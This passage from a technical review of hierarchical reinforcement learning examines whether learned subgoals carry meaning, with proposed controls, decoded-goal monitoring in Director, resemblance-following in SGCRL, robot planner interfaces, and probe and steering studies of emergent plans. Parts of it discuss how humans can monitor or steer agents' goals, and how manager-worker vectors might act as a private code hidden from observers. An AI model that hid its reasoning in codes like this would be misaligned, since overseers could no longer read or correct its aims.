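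The case for keeping the hierarchy is stronger on longer tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on datasets of up to a billion transitions. In one comparison that used only imitation, a flat policy copied recorded actions directly, while a hierarchical one learned to predict a future state and then the action that leads towards it. On some tasks, including one where a robot arm must move eight cubes, policies without a hierarchy struggled to succeed at all.

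Neither exploration nor a better way to spread reward information can explain this gap, because imitation uses neither. Park and colleagues suggest that the action needed for a distant goal is a complicated function of the whole environment, and that splitting it into two steps makes each easier to learn. This supports the idea that subgoals can usefully divide a problem. But the agents learned from exact states, and their subgoals were also states, so the result does not show that a *learned* goal space acquires meaning. Zhou and Kao did not test SAW on the eight-cube task, and a flat policy trained with subgoals might also do better there.

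### Exploration may need meaningful subgoals

Subgoals still mattered in the 2019 result, although it is sometimes taken to show otherwise, because Explore & Exploit removed only the manager's choice of goals. Its exploring agent still had to learn to reach the places that the vectors described, since random goals would not have spread the ant around the maze if the agent had ignored them. Goal-based exploration therefore needs some grounding and dependence, even when nobody chooses the goals well.

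Choosing subgoals well can also help. Li and colleagues found that HESS, which selects exploratory subgoals directly, needed less experience than a manager given a novelty bonus. They explain that a manager with only a bonus cannot head for a promising area as soon as the agent detects it. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021) found that their method, whose final policy is also flat, learned a U-shaped ant maze faster with ideal subgoals than with learned ones. In both cases, the content of the subgoals affected learning. However, Klissarov and colleagues cite work from 2008 in which a badly matched hierarchy led to very poor exploration.

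The 2019 tasks also did not test the manager's vector as memory, because the agent could observe the full state. When the agent can observe only part of the state, the vector can carry information from earlier steps, and a higher score might then come from a private code between the manager and worker rather than from subgoals.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

A more informative experiment would change the goals and keep everything else the same. Three controls would be especially useful.

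**Shuffled goals.** The experimenter runs a trained agent but replaces each goal with one the manager sent at another time, so the goals are still typical of that manager but no longer suit the situation. If the score stays the same, the trained agent does not need the manager's choices. If the score falls, the worker probably depends on them, although unfamiliar combinations of state and goal could also cause the drop. A lower score would not establish grounding, because the score would also fall if the goals were a private code between the manager and the worker.

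One test is to collect experience twice with the same worker and the same interval between goals, once with the manager's goals and once with random ones. A flat agent then learns from each set of experience. If it learns equally well from both, the manager's choices added nothing to exploration.

One control gives a flat agent the same exploration bonus for novelty as the hierarchical agent. If the flat agent then scores as well, the bonus explains the hierarchical agent's lead.

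Published work has run versions of these controls, but each leaves a gap.

| Control | Closest published test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled goals | *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (2021) put the subgoals for moving several objects in random order, and performance fell significantly | Shuffling the goals of a trained manager |
| Random goals | Explore & Exploit used random goals and matched the hierarchy on three of four tasks | Changing only the goals, since this method also removed the hierarchy |
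| Random choice among plausible subgoals | *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) stopped using estimated value to select subgoals, and the agent took longer to reach its goals even where success rates were similar | Goals from the whole goal space, since a trained network proposed these |
| Matched exploration bonus | Plan2Explore had the same bonus weight as Director, and PPO received the extra NetHack rewards | The same bonus formula in the first case, and bonuses that change during an episode in the second |

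None of these studies applies all three controls to a single agent with a learned goal space. Shuffling would be the easiest to add because it requires only a trained agent and a recording of its goals.

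## Can a person read the goals and steer the agent with them?

If an agent has a decoder, a person can see roughly what goals its manager sets. Hafner and colleagues suggest that an observer could look back through Director's decoded goal images after a failure to find out what went wrong, and that in some situations a person or program monitoring the goals could step in while the agent is running. They add that Director does not try to solve such safety problems itself.

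When a robot acts quickly, reviewing its goals afterwards is more realistic than intervening while it runs. In Director's maze experiments, the ant robot acts 50 times a second and the manager sends a goal every eight steps, so each goal lasts 0.16 seconds and a one-minute episode contains 375 of them. A person could study these goals after the episode, but only an automated monitor could check each one before the worker acts on it.

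The Director experiments also had no human subjects. They provide examples of pictures that made sense to the researchers, but no data on how often an observer can predict the worker's behaviour from a picture.

### What a decoded picture leaves out

Director's walking robot has already shown that a decoded picture can omit the speed a goal specifies. For a simulated humanoid, the decoded goals showed a stretched body with open arms, and the worker responded with energetic forward jumps, which an observer could hardly have predicted from the picture. The goal vector can also contain information from earlier observations, so two goals with the same picture may specify different things.

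The picture also doesn't show how much each part of the goal affects the worker's reward. Suppose a goal is (3, 0.5), where the first number makes the decoder draw a purple wall and the second makes it draw a balloon. Under Director's max-cosine reward, a worker that matches only the wall, at (3, 0), gets 0.97, while one that matches only the balloon, at (0, 0.5), gets 0.03. The decoder might still draw both objects equally clearly.

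Hafner and colleagues suggest adding masks, which would let the manager specify only the relevant parts of a state. If the worker's reward used the same masks, an observer could see which parts of the picture affected that reward. The observer still couldn't tell from a mask how the worker would reach the goal. In Pong, for example, the decoded goal shows a higher score but not the play that would produce it.

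### Setting a subgoal does not change the aim

Replacing a subgoal by hand is easiest in HIRO, where the goal (4, 0) means moving 4 units along the first axis. In Director, a person has to supply a full state of the world model. They could try feeding a photograph of the desired scene to the representation network, but that network also takes the previous state and action as input. A photograph of a robot in mid-stride does not show how fast it is moving, so missing velocities make goals harder to write as well as to read. The fixed-goal test on Seaquest avoided this difficulty by replaying goals that the manager had already sent.

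Even a well-chosen subgoal changes only the next stretch of behaviour. Suppose the manager in the key-and-door task earns its reward when the door opens, and a person who wants the door to stay shut sends the worker to the west wall. Eight steps later, the manager chooses again and sends the worker back to the key. The manager's aim is encoded in its weights, which were shaped by training on the reward. To keep the door shut, the person would have to retrain the manager with a different reward or choose every subgoal in its place.

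A person who reads the subgoals learns the manager's aim only indirectly. Suppose another manager is rewarded when the agent drops the key down a well. Both managers first send the worker to the key, and the decoded pictures may be identical. The reader could tell the managers apart by their later subgoals, but by then the agent would already have the key.

Abel and Ho describe an animal psychology experiment that tests for an aim more directly. A rat learns where to find water in a maze, and then the experimenters move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal and not just following a habit.

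An equivalent test for a manager would be to move the reward and check whether the subgoals change. Director's manager would probably fail at first because its only input is the current state. Unless that state shows that the reward has moved, the manager will keep outputting subgoals for the old location until further training changes its weights.

### Workers that follow resemblance

Director rewards its worker for resembling the goal state, whether or not the worker has reached the place the manager intended. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly resemblance can attract an agent. It studies Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL), which trains an agent without a manager. The agent always collects experience while pursuing one difficult goal, without rewards, demonstrations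 or subgoals.

SGCRL learns two encoders. The first, ψ, turns a state into a unit vector. The second, φ, turns a state and an action into a vector, and training pulls φ(s, a) towards the ψ vectors of the states that tend to follow. The policy favours actions with a high score φ(s, a) · ψ(g), where g is the goal.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that if φ(s, a) equals the average ψ vector of the states that follow, maximising this score is equivalent to maximising the expected value of

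Σ γ^t ψ(s_t) · ψ(g).

The agent therefore acts as if each state gave a reward equal to its similarity to the goal. Suppose γ is 0.9, the true goal is six steps away, and a patch with the same vector as the goal is two steps away. Both have a similarity of 1, and all other states have 0. Going to the patch and staying there is worth 0.9² / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1, while going straight to the goal and staying there is worth about 5.3.

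The researchers tested the prediction in simulated mazes by intervening in three ways:

- **Moving the start.** At several stages of training, they placed the agent closer to the goal. It went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.
- **Planting a look-alike.** They gave a patch of one room in a four-room maze the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often than in a control run. It frequently made a detour into the patch even when it also reached the true goal.
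- **Marking a room as unlike the goal.** They gave every state in one room the vector −ψ(g). The agent avoided the room during training and testing, and found another route to the goal.

The researchers present these results mainly as maps of the agent's movements, which show the direction of the effect better than its size. The last intervention suggests a way to steer an agent without changing its goal, although they call it preliminary. Steering this way requires access to the encoder and a list of states to avoid.

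Following resemblance also has benefits. In the ordinary four-room maze, SGCRL had a success rate of 98%, compared with 90% for a standard agent given a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus for novelty. When a meaningless random number was added to the observations in one room, the agent with the novelty bonus visited 91% of the enlarged state space, while SGCRL visited only 36%. SGCRL's success rate fell by about 8%, compared with 11% for the other agent.

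Another experiment used a simplified agent that stored a 16-number vector for each state. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal. The vectors evidently make exploration more efficient, but changing one state's vector also changes its similarity to many others, so unintended resemblances can arise.

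### From one policy to a hierarchy

The result applies in principle to Director's worker, because Director rewards it for reaching states similar to the goal. A worker sent to one purple wall could earn almost the full reward at another if the latent states at the two walls were similar. An observer would see a purple wall in both the decoded goal and the camera image, and might not notice that the worker was in the wrong part of the maze.

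Two features of Director probably reduce this risk. Its latent states summarise past observations, so they can distinguish places that look the same. Its manager also learns from the task reward, so it can learn to request something else if requesting the purple wall keeps leading the worker to the wrong place. Training does not correct goals that a person sets by hand in this way.

SGCRL has a different safeguard. Before the agent finds its goal, training lowers the visited states' similarity to the goal, which makes them less attractive. After the agent finds the goal, similarity rises along the successful path. Director's world model has no equivalent training term. The SGCRL study did not include a hierarchical agent, so the size of the problem in such agents is unknown. Adding a state that resembles the goal to a trained Director agent's environment would test this directly.

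### Goals unlike those in training

A person may also write a goal that corresponds to no state, which can easily happen when combining goals. Abel and Ho use the example of a rat and several pieces of cheese to show that averaging the best behaviours for two goals may not always give the best behaviour for both. Averaging the goals themselves can also fail. On a grid with the key at (2, 7) and the door at (10, 3), the average is (6, 5), which contains neither.

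Learned vectors sometimes combine more usefully. Bastankhah and colleagues added the vectors of two goals in the same room, rescaled the sum to length 1, and trained the simplified agent with it. Across six random seeds, the agent reached the two goals about equally often and visited both in many episodes. But the agent trained with the combined vector, so the result does not show that a worker would respond correctly to a combination it had not trained with.

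In another experiment, the agent received a random vector that matched no state in the maze. At first it explored the whole maze systematically, but each area lost its similarity to the vector as training continued. Eventually the similarity fell to zero for every state, and the agent wandered at random indefinitely.

Once training has ended, the worker cannot adjust in this way. Its response to an unfamiliar vector depends on how its network extrapolates. It may go to a familiar place instead, or ignore the vector. The worker can fail even with a familiar goal if the situation is unfamiliar, for example if the goal is the door and the agent has no key.

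*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar problems in a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model can receive images of the desired near future as subgoals. During training, these can be real frames from later in a recording, but when the robot is working, an image generator has to produce them. The researchers therefore also trained the model on many generated images to prepare it for their flaws.

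A robot model may ignore its instructions in scenes where the recordings always show the same behaviour, just as a worker may ignore its goal when it can infer the right action from the state alone. To test for this, the researchers reversed a familiar task and told the robot to put the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish bin. The test is useful because a robot that repeated its usual behaviour would fail it. The new model did significantly better than two earlier ones.

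### Vectors, words and pictures in current robots

Many recent robots combine a slow planner with a fast controller, much like a manager and a worker. The planner is often a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a general scheme in which the planner can send the controller a subtask, a plan or a goal.

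These systems learn mainly by imitating actions recorded while human operators controlled the robots remotely. The controller usually receives no reward for reaching a goal, so these robots provide evidence about the interface rather than about hierarchical reinforcement learning.

Helix, which the humanoid-robot company Figure released in February 2025 (Curiosity, *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*), has a planner that communicates with its controller through a vector (Figure, *Helix*). *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) instead uses short commands in ordinary language. Physical Intelligence's 2026 model can combine language with pictures.

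| System | What the planner sends | How often it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | One continuous latent vector | 7 to 9 times a second |
| Hi Robot | A short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce" | Every second, and whenever the user speaks |
| π0.7 | A subtask in words, with optional subgoal images | Images update with each new subtask, or after 4 seconds |

The Helix planner has 7 billion parameters and the controller has 80 million. The controller produces 200 actions a second, so each vector from the planner covers roughly 22 to 29 actions. Figure trained both parts together on about 500 hours of recordings, using a loss that compares the robot's actions with the operator's. Gradients pass from the controller through the vector into the planner. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided this kind of end-to-end training because it gives the goal vector no meaning of its own.

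Figure says that the vector its planner sends to the controller encodes "high-level behavioral intent", but it describes no decoder and no training step that compares the vector with an outcome. A person can tell the planner in words to pick up an object, but cannot readily inspect or write the vector itself. Researchers could try replaying recorded vectors in other scenes or training a decoder afterwards, but Figure's announcement reports neither test.

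Helix 02, the successor to Helix, still uses latent goals. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. The planner sequences behaviours and passes them to the controller as latent vectors, so an overseer has no written list of the next steps.

Helix 02 adds a third network, which handles balance and movement 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on human motion data with reinforcement learning in simulation, an exception to the general reliance on imitation. It receives target joint positions from the controller. These targets have a clear physical meaning, but they change too quickly and describe too little of the task to be much use to a human overseer.

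### What language makes possible

Hi Robot's commands are easier to read and set. The researchers split recordings of human-controlled robots into short skills, most lasting one to three seconds, and labelled each in words. The controller learned to reproduce the actions that went with each label, so a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce" was linked to recorded behaviour before the planner sent it.

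Shi and colleagues replaced the planner with a human expert to test whether a person could set the commands. The controller carried out the expert's commands almost flawlessly on three tasks, which were clearing a table, making a sandwich and collecting groceries. This is the clearest evidence here that a person can steer the agent through the interface. However, the expert chose commands that seemed likely to succeed, so the result does not show that the controller could follow any sentence a user might write.

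The researchers also replaced Hi Robot's own planner with GPT-4o, a general vision-language model. GPT-4o sometimes sent nonsensical commands, such as "pick up bermuda triangle", and sometimes called every object a plate or a spoon. Anyone reading the commands could spot these errors. Evaluators, who did not know which system was running, checked each command against the user's request and the scene. For robots without a planner, they had to infer the intention from the robot's movements. Over 20 trials per task for each method, Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's.

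Language also leaves out details. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. Their subgoal images can show the intended position of both the object and the gripper, from up to three cameras. Adding the images improved the robot's performance on unusual instructions, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate. But a still image, like Director's decoded goals, does not specify how fast the robot should move. The model receives the desired speed separately, as text.

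This robot's controller receives the task, the subtask and other text along with the image, and training sometimes omitted the image or the subtask so that the model could work without either. A person who can read the image therefore cannot assume that the robot is following it. Giving the robot a picture of one object and a command to pick up another would show whether the image or the command has more influence.

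These planners also differ from Director's manager in taking the user's request as an input. If someone tells Hi Robot "that's not trash", the planner can change its later commands as well as the current one. How it responds depends on its training. A version not trained on synthetic user requests often ignored such corrections or added ingredients the user had forbidden.

Imitation probably helps keep the commands meaningful too, because the recordings and their labels stay fixed while the controller learns. If developers trained the planner and controller together on task reward alone, the planner could start using familiar commands to mean something else. For example, "pick up the cup" might trigger some other useful behaviour. The results for these robots do not show whether this would happen.

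With π0.7, a person can also use commands to make a lasting change to the high-level policy, which plans the robot's steps. In one example, a person guided the robot step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task that was new to it. These instructions changed only the robot's next steps, but Ai and colleagues explain that developers can then train the high-level policy on the recorded instructions, so that it learns to give similar ones by itself.

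## Do networks form a subgoal interface without being designed to?

In the hierarchical agents described so far, the designers decided in advance that there would be a manager, a worker and a vector between them. A network without that division might still develop something like it during training. Suppose a single recurrent network has learned the key-and-door task. The claim that it has formed a subgoal such as "go to the key" could mean any of three things:

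1. A person who sees only the network's activations can tell whether the agent is heading for the key or the door.
2. Changing those activations from "key" to "door" sends the agent to the door.
3. One part of the network chooses the subgoal and writes it into the activations, and another part reads it and chooses actions that bring it about.

Only the third claim describes a subgoal interface. The first can be true of a network that doesn't use the information, and the second can be true of a network with no separate parts to act as manager and worker.

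### How to test each claim

The usual tool for testing the first claim is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays unchanged. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score w_k · e, where e is the activation vector and w_k is a learned vector of the same length. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose e is (0.9, 0.1), the vector for "key" is (2, 0) and the vector for "door" is (0, 2). The scores are 1.8 and 0.2, so the probe gives "key" a probability of 0.83. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it reads the answer from the activations instead of computing the answer itself.

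Even a simple probe can predict the subgoal when the network doesn't compute it. If the agent's input shows whether it holds the key, the probe can infer the subgoal from activations that merely copy the input. A good control is a second probe trained on the raw input, which should do worse than the first if the network computes the subgoal.

A causal intervention tests the second claim. Adding the "door" vector to the activations in the example gives (0.9, 2.1), which raises the probe's probability for "door" to 0.92. This change follows from arithmetic alone, and the agent may still walk to the key. If it does, the network was not using the direction that the probe found. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how language models write rhymes, makes the same distinction. It calls a location in the network "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there much better than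 elsewhere. It calls the location "causally active" only if replacing its activations with those from a run aimed at a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

A large change to a network's activations will usually alter its behaviour somehow, so interventions also need to be compared with random changes of the same size. When researchers train an intervention to produce the behaviour they want, the training may add an ability that the network did not have.

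The third claim is harder to define precisely because every layer of a deep network passes activations to the next, so in a trivial sense something always writes and something else reads. For the comparison with a manager and a worker to be informative, the subgoal should pass through a limited set of activations, and the writing and reading parts should be separable. The reading part should still carry out subgoals if another source replaces the writing part. Blocking those activations should stop the agent from heading for the key but leave it able to walk.

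### Predicting agents with hidden subgoals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) tested the first two claims directly and built part of what the third requires. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they trained sequence models to predict other agents' next actions, then looked for those agents' subgoals in the models' activations.

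In both environments, an agent has to step on coloured squares in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The first is a 7 by 7 grid with eight colours and four walls. In the second, a simulated ant crosses a 4 by 4 grid with four colours and one wall, and the agent sets the torque at each of the ant's eight joints. The layout changes at random between episodes.

The training data are recordings of expert agents' observations and actions, with no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. In the grid world, the colours always come in fixed pairs (0 then 1, 2 then 3, and so on), so each pair counts as one subgoal. For the ant, each colour is a subgoal.

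The grid-world model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The ant model is a state-space model, which has a recurrent memory. Both learn to predict the next action and, with an adjustable weight, the next observation. In both, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector of 256 numbers. Neither model is given the subgoals during training. But an ant that has been walking towards blue will probably keep walking towards blue, so a model that has inferred the subgoal will make better predictions.

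The test tasks are longer than the training tasks and combine the subgoals in new ways. The grid-world recordings cover 16 tasks of three pairs each. The test task has six pairs, and none of its five transitions between consecutive pairs occurs in the training tasks. The ant trains on sequences of three colours and is tested on a sequence of four, again with only new transitions.

### What the probes found

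Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of the grid-world transformer to identify the expert's current subgoal. In a six-layer model, accuracy jumped from about 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the layers. Guessing among four subgoals would be right about 25% of the time, so probes on the early layers barely beat guessing. These layers serve as a rough control because their activations are closest to the raw input.

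An accuracy of 50% is better than it looks because an agent heading for red may take the same first steps as one heading for green, so even an ideal observer could not tell them apart at the start of each stage. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent took more steps, as one would expect if the model were gathering evidence. In models trained for a long time, accuracy fell again near the output layer.

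This supports the first claim for the grid world, where the researchers ran the probes.

### Steering with a linear controller

To test the second claim, the researchers inserted a small controller between two layers of the trained model. It changes the residual stream e by the rule

e ← e + Ue,

where U is a matrix. In the grid world U has rank 16, which means that it takes 16 weighted sums of the activations and adds 16 fixed directions to the stream in proportion to them. They trained one controller per subgoal on recordings with the true subgoal labels, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. Each controller learned to make the model predict the actions of an expert pursuing that subgoal.

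The model then acted in the environment while the controllers were switched by hand in the order that the test task required. With controllers near the middle of the model, the agents solved the new tasks at a high rate without retraining on them. Controllers in other layers worked less well.

The best layers for steering are therefore not simply the best layers for decoding. Probes could still read the subgoal well after the middle, so relying on probe accuracy alone could easily have put the controller in the wrong place. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that turning a subgoal into individual actions takes several layers of computation, so a change made close to the output would come too late to use those layers.

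Because the controllers were trained, they might have taught the model to seek each colour instead of triggering an ability it already had. This is less likely given their size, since a rank-16 controller has at most 8,192 trainable parameters, while the transformer's six layers have about 3 million. Controllers also tended to generalise better when the model had been pretrained for longer, so the outcome depended on what the model had learned. A stronger test would put the same controllers into a model trained on agents that wandered without subgoals.

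Some models failed to develop the ability when next-observation prediction had a very low weight in training, though the researchers suspect this is specific to their environment. Moderate weight decay, which discourages large parameters, helped, but too much hurt. Random errors in the expert recordings made little difference.

### Finding the subgoals without labels

The hand-switched controllers relied on someone who knew the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues next built a *metacontroller*, a second network that has to discover both the subgoals and the times to change them. It works in three stages:

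- An encoder proposes a code z̃_t of eight numbers at each step.
- A switching unit outputs a gate β_t between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the proposal to adopt.
- A decoder turns the resulting code z_t into a controller matrix U_t for the residual stream.

The gate combines the old code with the proposal:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

Suppose the old code is (1, 0) and the proposal is (0, 1). A gate of 0 keeps (1, 0), a gate of 1 replaces it with (0, 1), and a gate of 0.1 gives (0.9, 0.1). If the gate stayed at 0.1 for ten steps, about 35% of the old code would remain, so the equation allows both gradual blending and complete switches.

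During this training, the encoder sees the whole recording, including the future. It needs this because an agent's subgoal often becomes clear only later. The switching unit sees only the past, so that it can still work when the agent acts for real. The training loss is

prediction error for the actions + α · KL(proposal ‖ standard normal),

and the weights of the original model, the base model, stay fixed. The second term charges the encoder for every piece of information it passes on. Without that charge, it could simply transmit the coming actions.

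After training, the gate stayed near 0 most of the time and rose to nearly 1 when the expert changed subgoal. The researchers stress that no term in the loss penalises switching, whereas option methods have often needed one, such as Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost. The loss does indirectly favour keeping the same code for long stretches, though, because each informative new code adds to the loss. While the gate is at 0, the model ignores the encoder's proposals, so the encoder can propose pure noise, which adds nothing.

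Kobayashi and colleagues call the match between switches and true subgoals essentially perfect. They support this with plots of three example trajectories from each environment, and they judged by eye which training runs had aligned switches, so there is no overall score for the match.

### What the codes do

A code could mark the right stretch of time without representing a destination. To check, the researchers ran the ant with random codes and noted which ones were active when it reached a given colour. They then imposed those codes in new layouts. They had therefore fixed the link between code and colour before the new trials, as a test of grounding requires.

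Imposing a "go to blue" code 30 steps into an episode raised the rate of reaching the goal from 23% to 36%. In the second test, imposing the code for colour 1 right after the ant reached colour 0 raised success from 10% to 24%, even though the training tasks never contain that transition.

The codes evidently keep some of their meaning across situations, but the ant still missed its target in about two-thirds of the first set of trials and three-quarters of the second. These failures may partly result from how the researchers collected the codes, since a random code can happen to be active when the ant arrives. Steering an agent by writing such codes would require a better mapping between codes and targets.

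### Why the base model had to stay frozen

When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together on the same loss, the aligned switches disappeared. For most values of α, the gate opened only once, at the start of the sequence.

They examined the difference by varying α and plotting prediction error against the amount of information in the codes. With a frozen base model, the curve has a sudden step at the point where switches match the subgoals. A little extra information there greatly reduces the error, so a wide range of α values leads to that solution. With joint training, the curve has no such step.

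A plausible explanation is that one code can describe a whole task. The grid world has only 16 training tasks, which four bits are enough to distinguish. If the base model can change, it can learn to expand such a code into a full sequence of subgoals, so one switch is enough. A frozen model never learned to do this but can already head for a colour, so the metacontroller has to supply subgoals one at a time. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test this account directly, but it fits the single early switch, which resembles the lone option that takes over an entire task in option-critic agents. Freezing also has something in common with the blocked gradients in FeUdal Networks, since both stop training from changing what the vectors mean through the part that acts on them.

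For joint training in the grid world, both networks started from random weights. In the ant task, the base model started from its pretrained weights and kept learning. Starting with a good representation was therefore not enough to produce aligned switches if the weights could keep changing. The curves come from one randomly chosen base model in each environment, with ten runs for each value of α.

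### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The metacontroller's encoder uses information from the future, so it cannot control an agent that is still acting. For new tasks, a procedure called internal reinforcement learning replaces the encoder with a policy that uses only past information and learns from the task reward. The policy reads the residual stream and outputs a code, which the decoder turns into a controller. The base model acts under that controller until the gate passes a threshold, and then the policy picks another code.

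This is effectively a manager and a worker, but the worker never receives a goal reward. It can carry out subgoals because it learned to imitate agents that did. Its weights no longer change, so the non-stationarity that HIRO is designed to correct does not arise for the manager.

The agent receives a single reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence. The main baseline fine-tuned the pretrained base model on its individual actions with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common for language models. GRPO compares each episode's reward with the average of its batch, so it learns nothing from a batch in which every episode scores zero. The pretrained model had a chance on the order of one in a million of completing the test task by random sampling, and the baseline learned nothing in a million episodes.

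Internal reinforcement learning reached a high median success rate in both environments across 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of ten base models. The ant scores are success rates divided by the expert's rate of 0.7, so a full score means success in 70% of episodes. The jointly trained metacontroller failed, and so did CompILE, an earlier method that also discovers subgoals from unlabelled recordings.

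Another variant separates exploration from credit assignment. Its gate was fixed at 1 in both training phases, so the policy chose a new code at every step. Its success rate started high but did not improve. Random codes were evidently good for finding the reward, but the agent still needed long-lasting codes to learn which of its decisions had led to it.

None of the baselines had a novelty bonus, and no flat agent learned from the successful agent's experience the way the shadow agent learned from HIRO's. The comparison therefore shows that random variation in single actions does not work on these tasks, but not whether a flat agent with a better source of experience would also succeed.

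### How much emerged, and how much was built

Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about their "overwhelming success" because their setting was so controlled. The models had 256-dimensional residual streams and at most about eight layers, and in each environment they tested the models on a single sequence of colours in varying layouts.

The training data matter more for the question of emergence, because every recording came from an agent that moved from one subgoal to the next. The model had to discover this hierarchy, which is an achievement, but the hierarchy was already in the behaviour. Human text and recordings of human work probably contain similar structure, with far less regular subgoals. The metacontroller was also more fragile than the base model. It found good codes only when the researchers removed the random errors from its own training recordings.

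The metacontroller is a designed manager, with a gate, a penalty on information and access to future steps. In terms of the third claim, the researchers supplied the writer of subgoals and found that the network already contained a reader. The worker still functioned when they replaced the source of subgoals, which is one of the two tests of separability. They did not block the model's own subgoal signal to see whether it would keep its motor skills but stop directing them toward a goal. It therefore remains uncertain whether the model's early layers act as the manager when no metacontroller is attached.

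Work in 2026 has so far extended the idea more than checked it. The programmer lucidrains (2025) began *metacontroller*, an open-source version, days after the paper appeared. By February 2026, contributors had an early version working on BabyAI, another grid world, and were still adding support for the coloured-square task. The project's notes report no success rates, so they can't be used to confirm the original figures.

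Two other papers look for control signals in the residual stream. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers robot policies by multiplying the activations of the network that produces the movements, to try to recover correct behaviour without retraining. It intervenes on what helps a robot succeed and does not select among subgoals. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) studies language models that reason in text before they answer. It uses the activations at the end of each sentence to test whether a hidden state with K possible values persists over several sentences and predicts how the activations will develop. Such a state would last about as long as a subgoal, but it could equally be a style of working, such as checking an earlier step.

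### Plans in an agent trained by reward alone

The Google models copied agents that already had subgoals. An agent trained only on reward has no such agents to copy, so it is a better test of whether subgoal structure arises unprompted. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

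The agent is a recurrent network with three layers and no explicit world model. It performs three rounds of computation before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. It trained on 250 million steps of play.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and probed for two concepts. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square. The second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five values: up, down, left, right and never. Both describe the future, so the researchers could label a position only after the episode ended.

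A probe for one square has 160 parameters, 32 for each value. The probes predicted both concepts far better than matching probes given the raw board. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the predictions, so the information about each square is in that square's own activations. Arrows drawn on the board to show the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

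In the examples, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans became steadily more accurate during the wait. Across the first 50 million steps of training, the agent started to benefit from such waiting at about the time the probes began to work well.

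### Pushing the agent onto the longer route

For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had taken it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

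The choice concerned the agent's own path in one set of levels and a box's path in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five separately trained probes or five random ones. The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random |
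|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The control is necessary because some random vectors also put the agent on the long route quite often, perhaps by disturbing the short route and making it less attractive. Results varied enormously from one random vector to the next, while the trained vectors worked much more reliably. The evidence for the trained vectors was weakest for box routes in the first layer, where they beat random vectors by about 25 points.

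In the examples shown, the intervention changed both the decoded plan and the agent's behaviour. This is good evidence for the first two claims. It is also evidence of grounding, since the meaning that the probe's labels gave each vector ("never step here", "push right from here") predicted what the agent would do in purpose-built levels. However, the levels were simple and the researchers repeated the intervention at every step, so the agent may have had little opportunity to restore its original plan.

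Bush and colleagues report similar signs of planning in a different type of network on Sokoban and in a small version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Is a stored plan a channel?

The Sokoban agent has a plan that a person can read and change. Whether it has an interface depends on which parts of the network write the plan and which parts read it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar recurrent Sokoban network, also trained without a world model. They found the plan in "path channels", each tied to a direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right.

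The network's convolutional weights connect these channels to one another. These weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so they extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from goals. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. The same weights carry those values back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative route can form.

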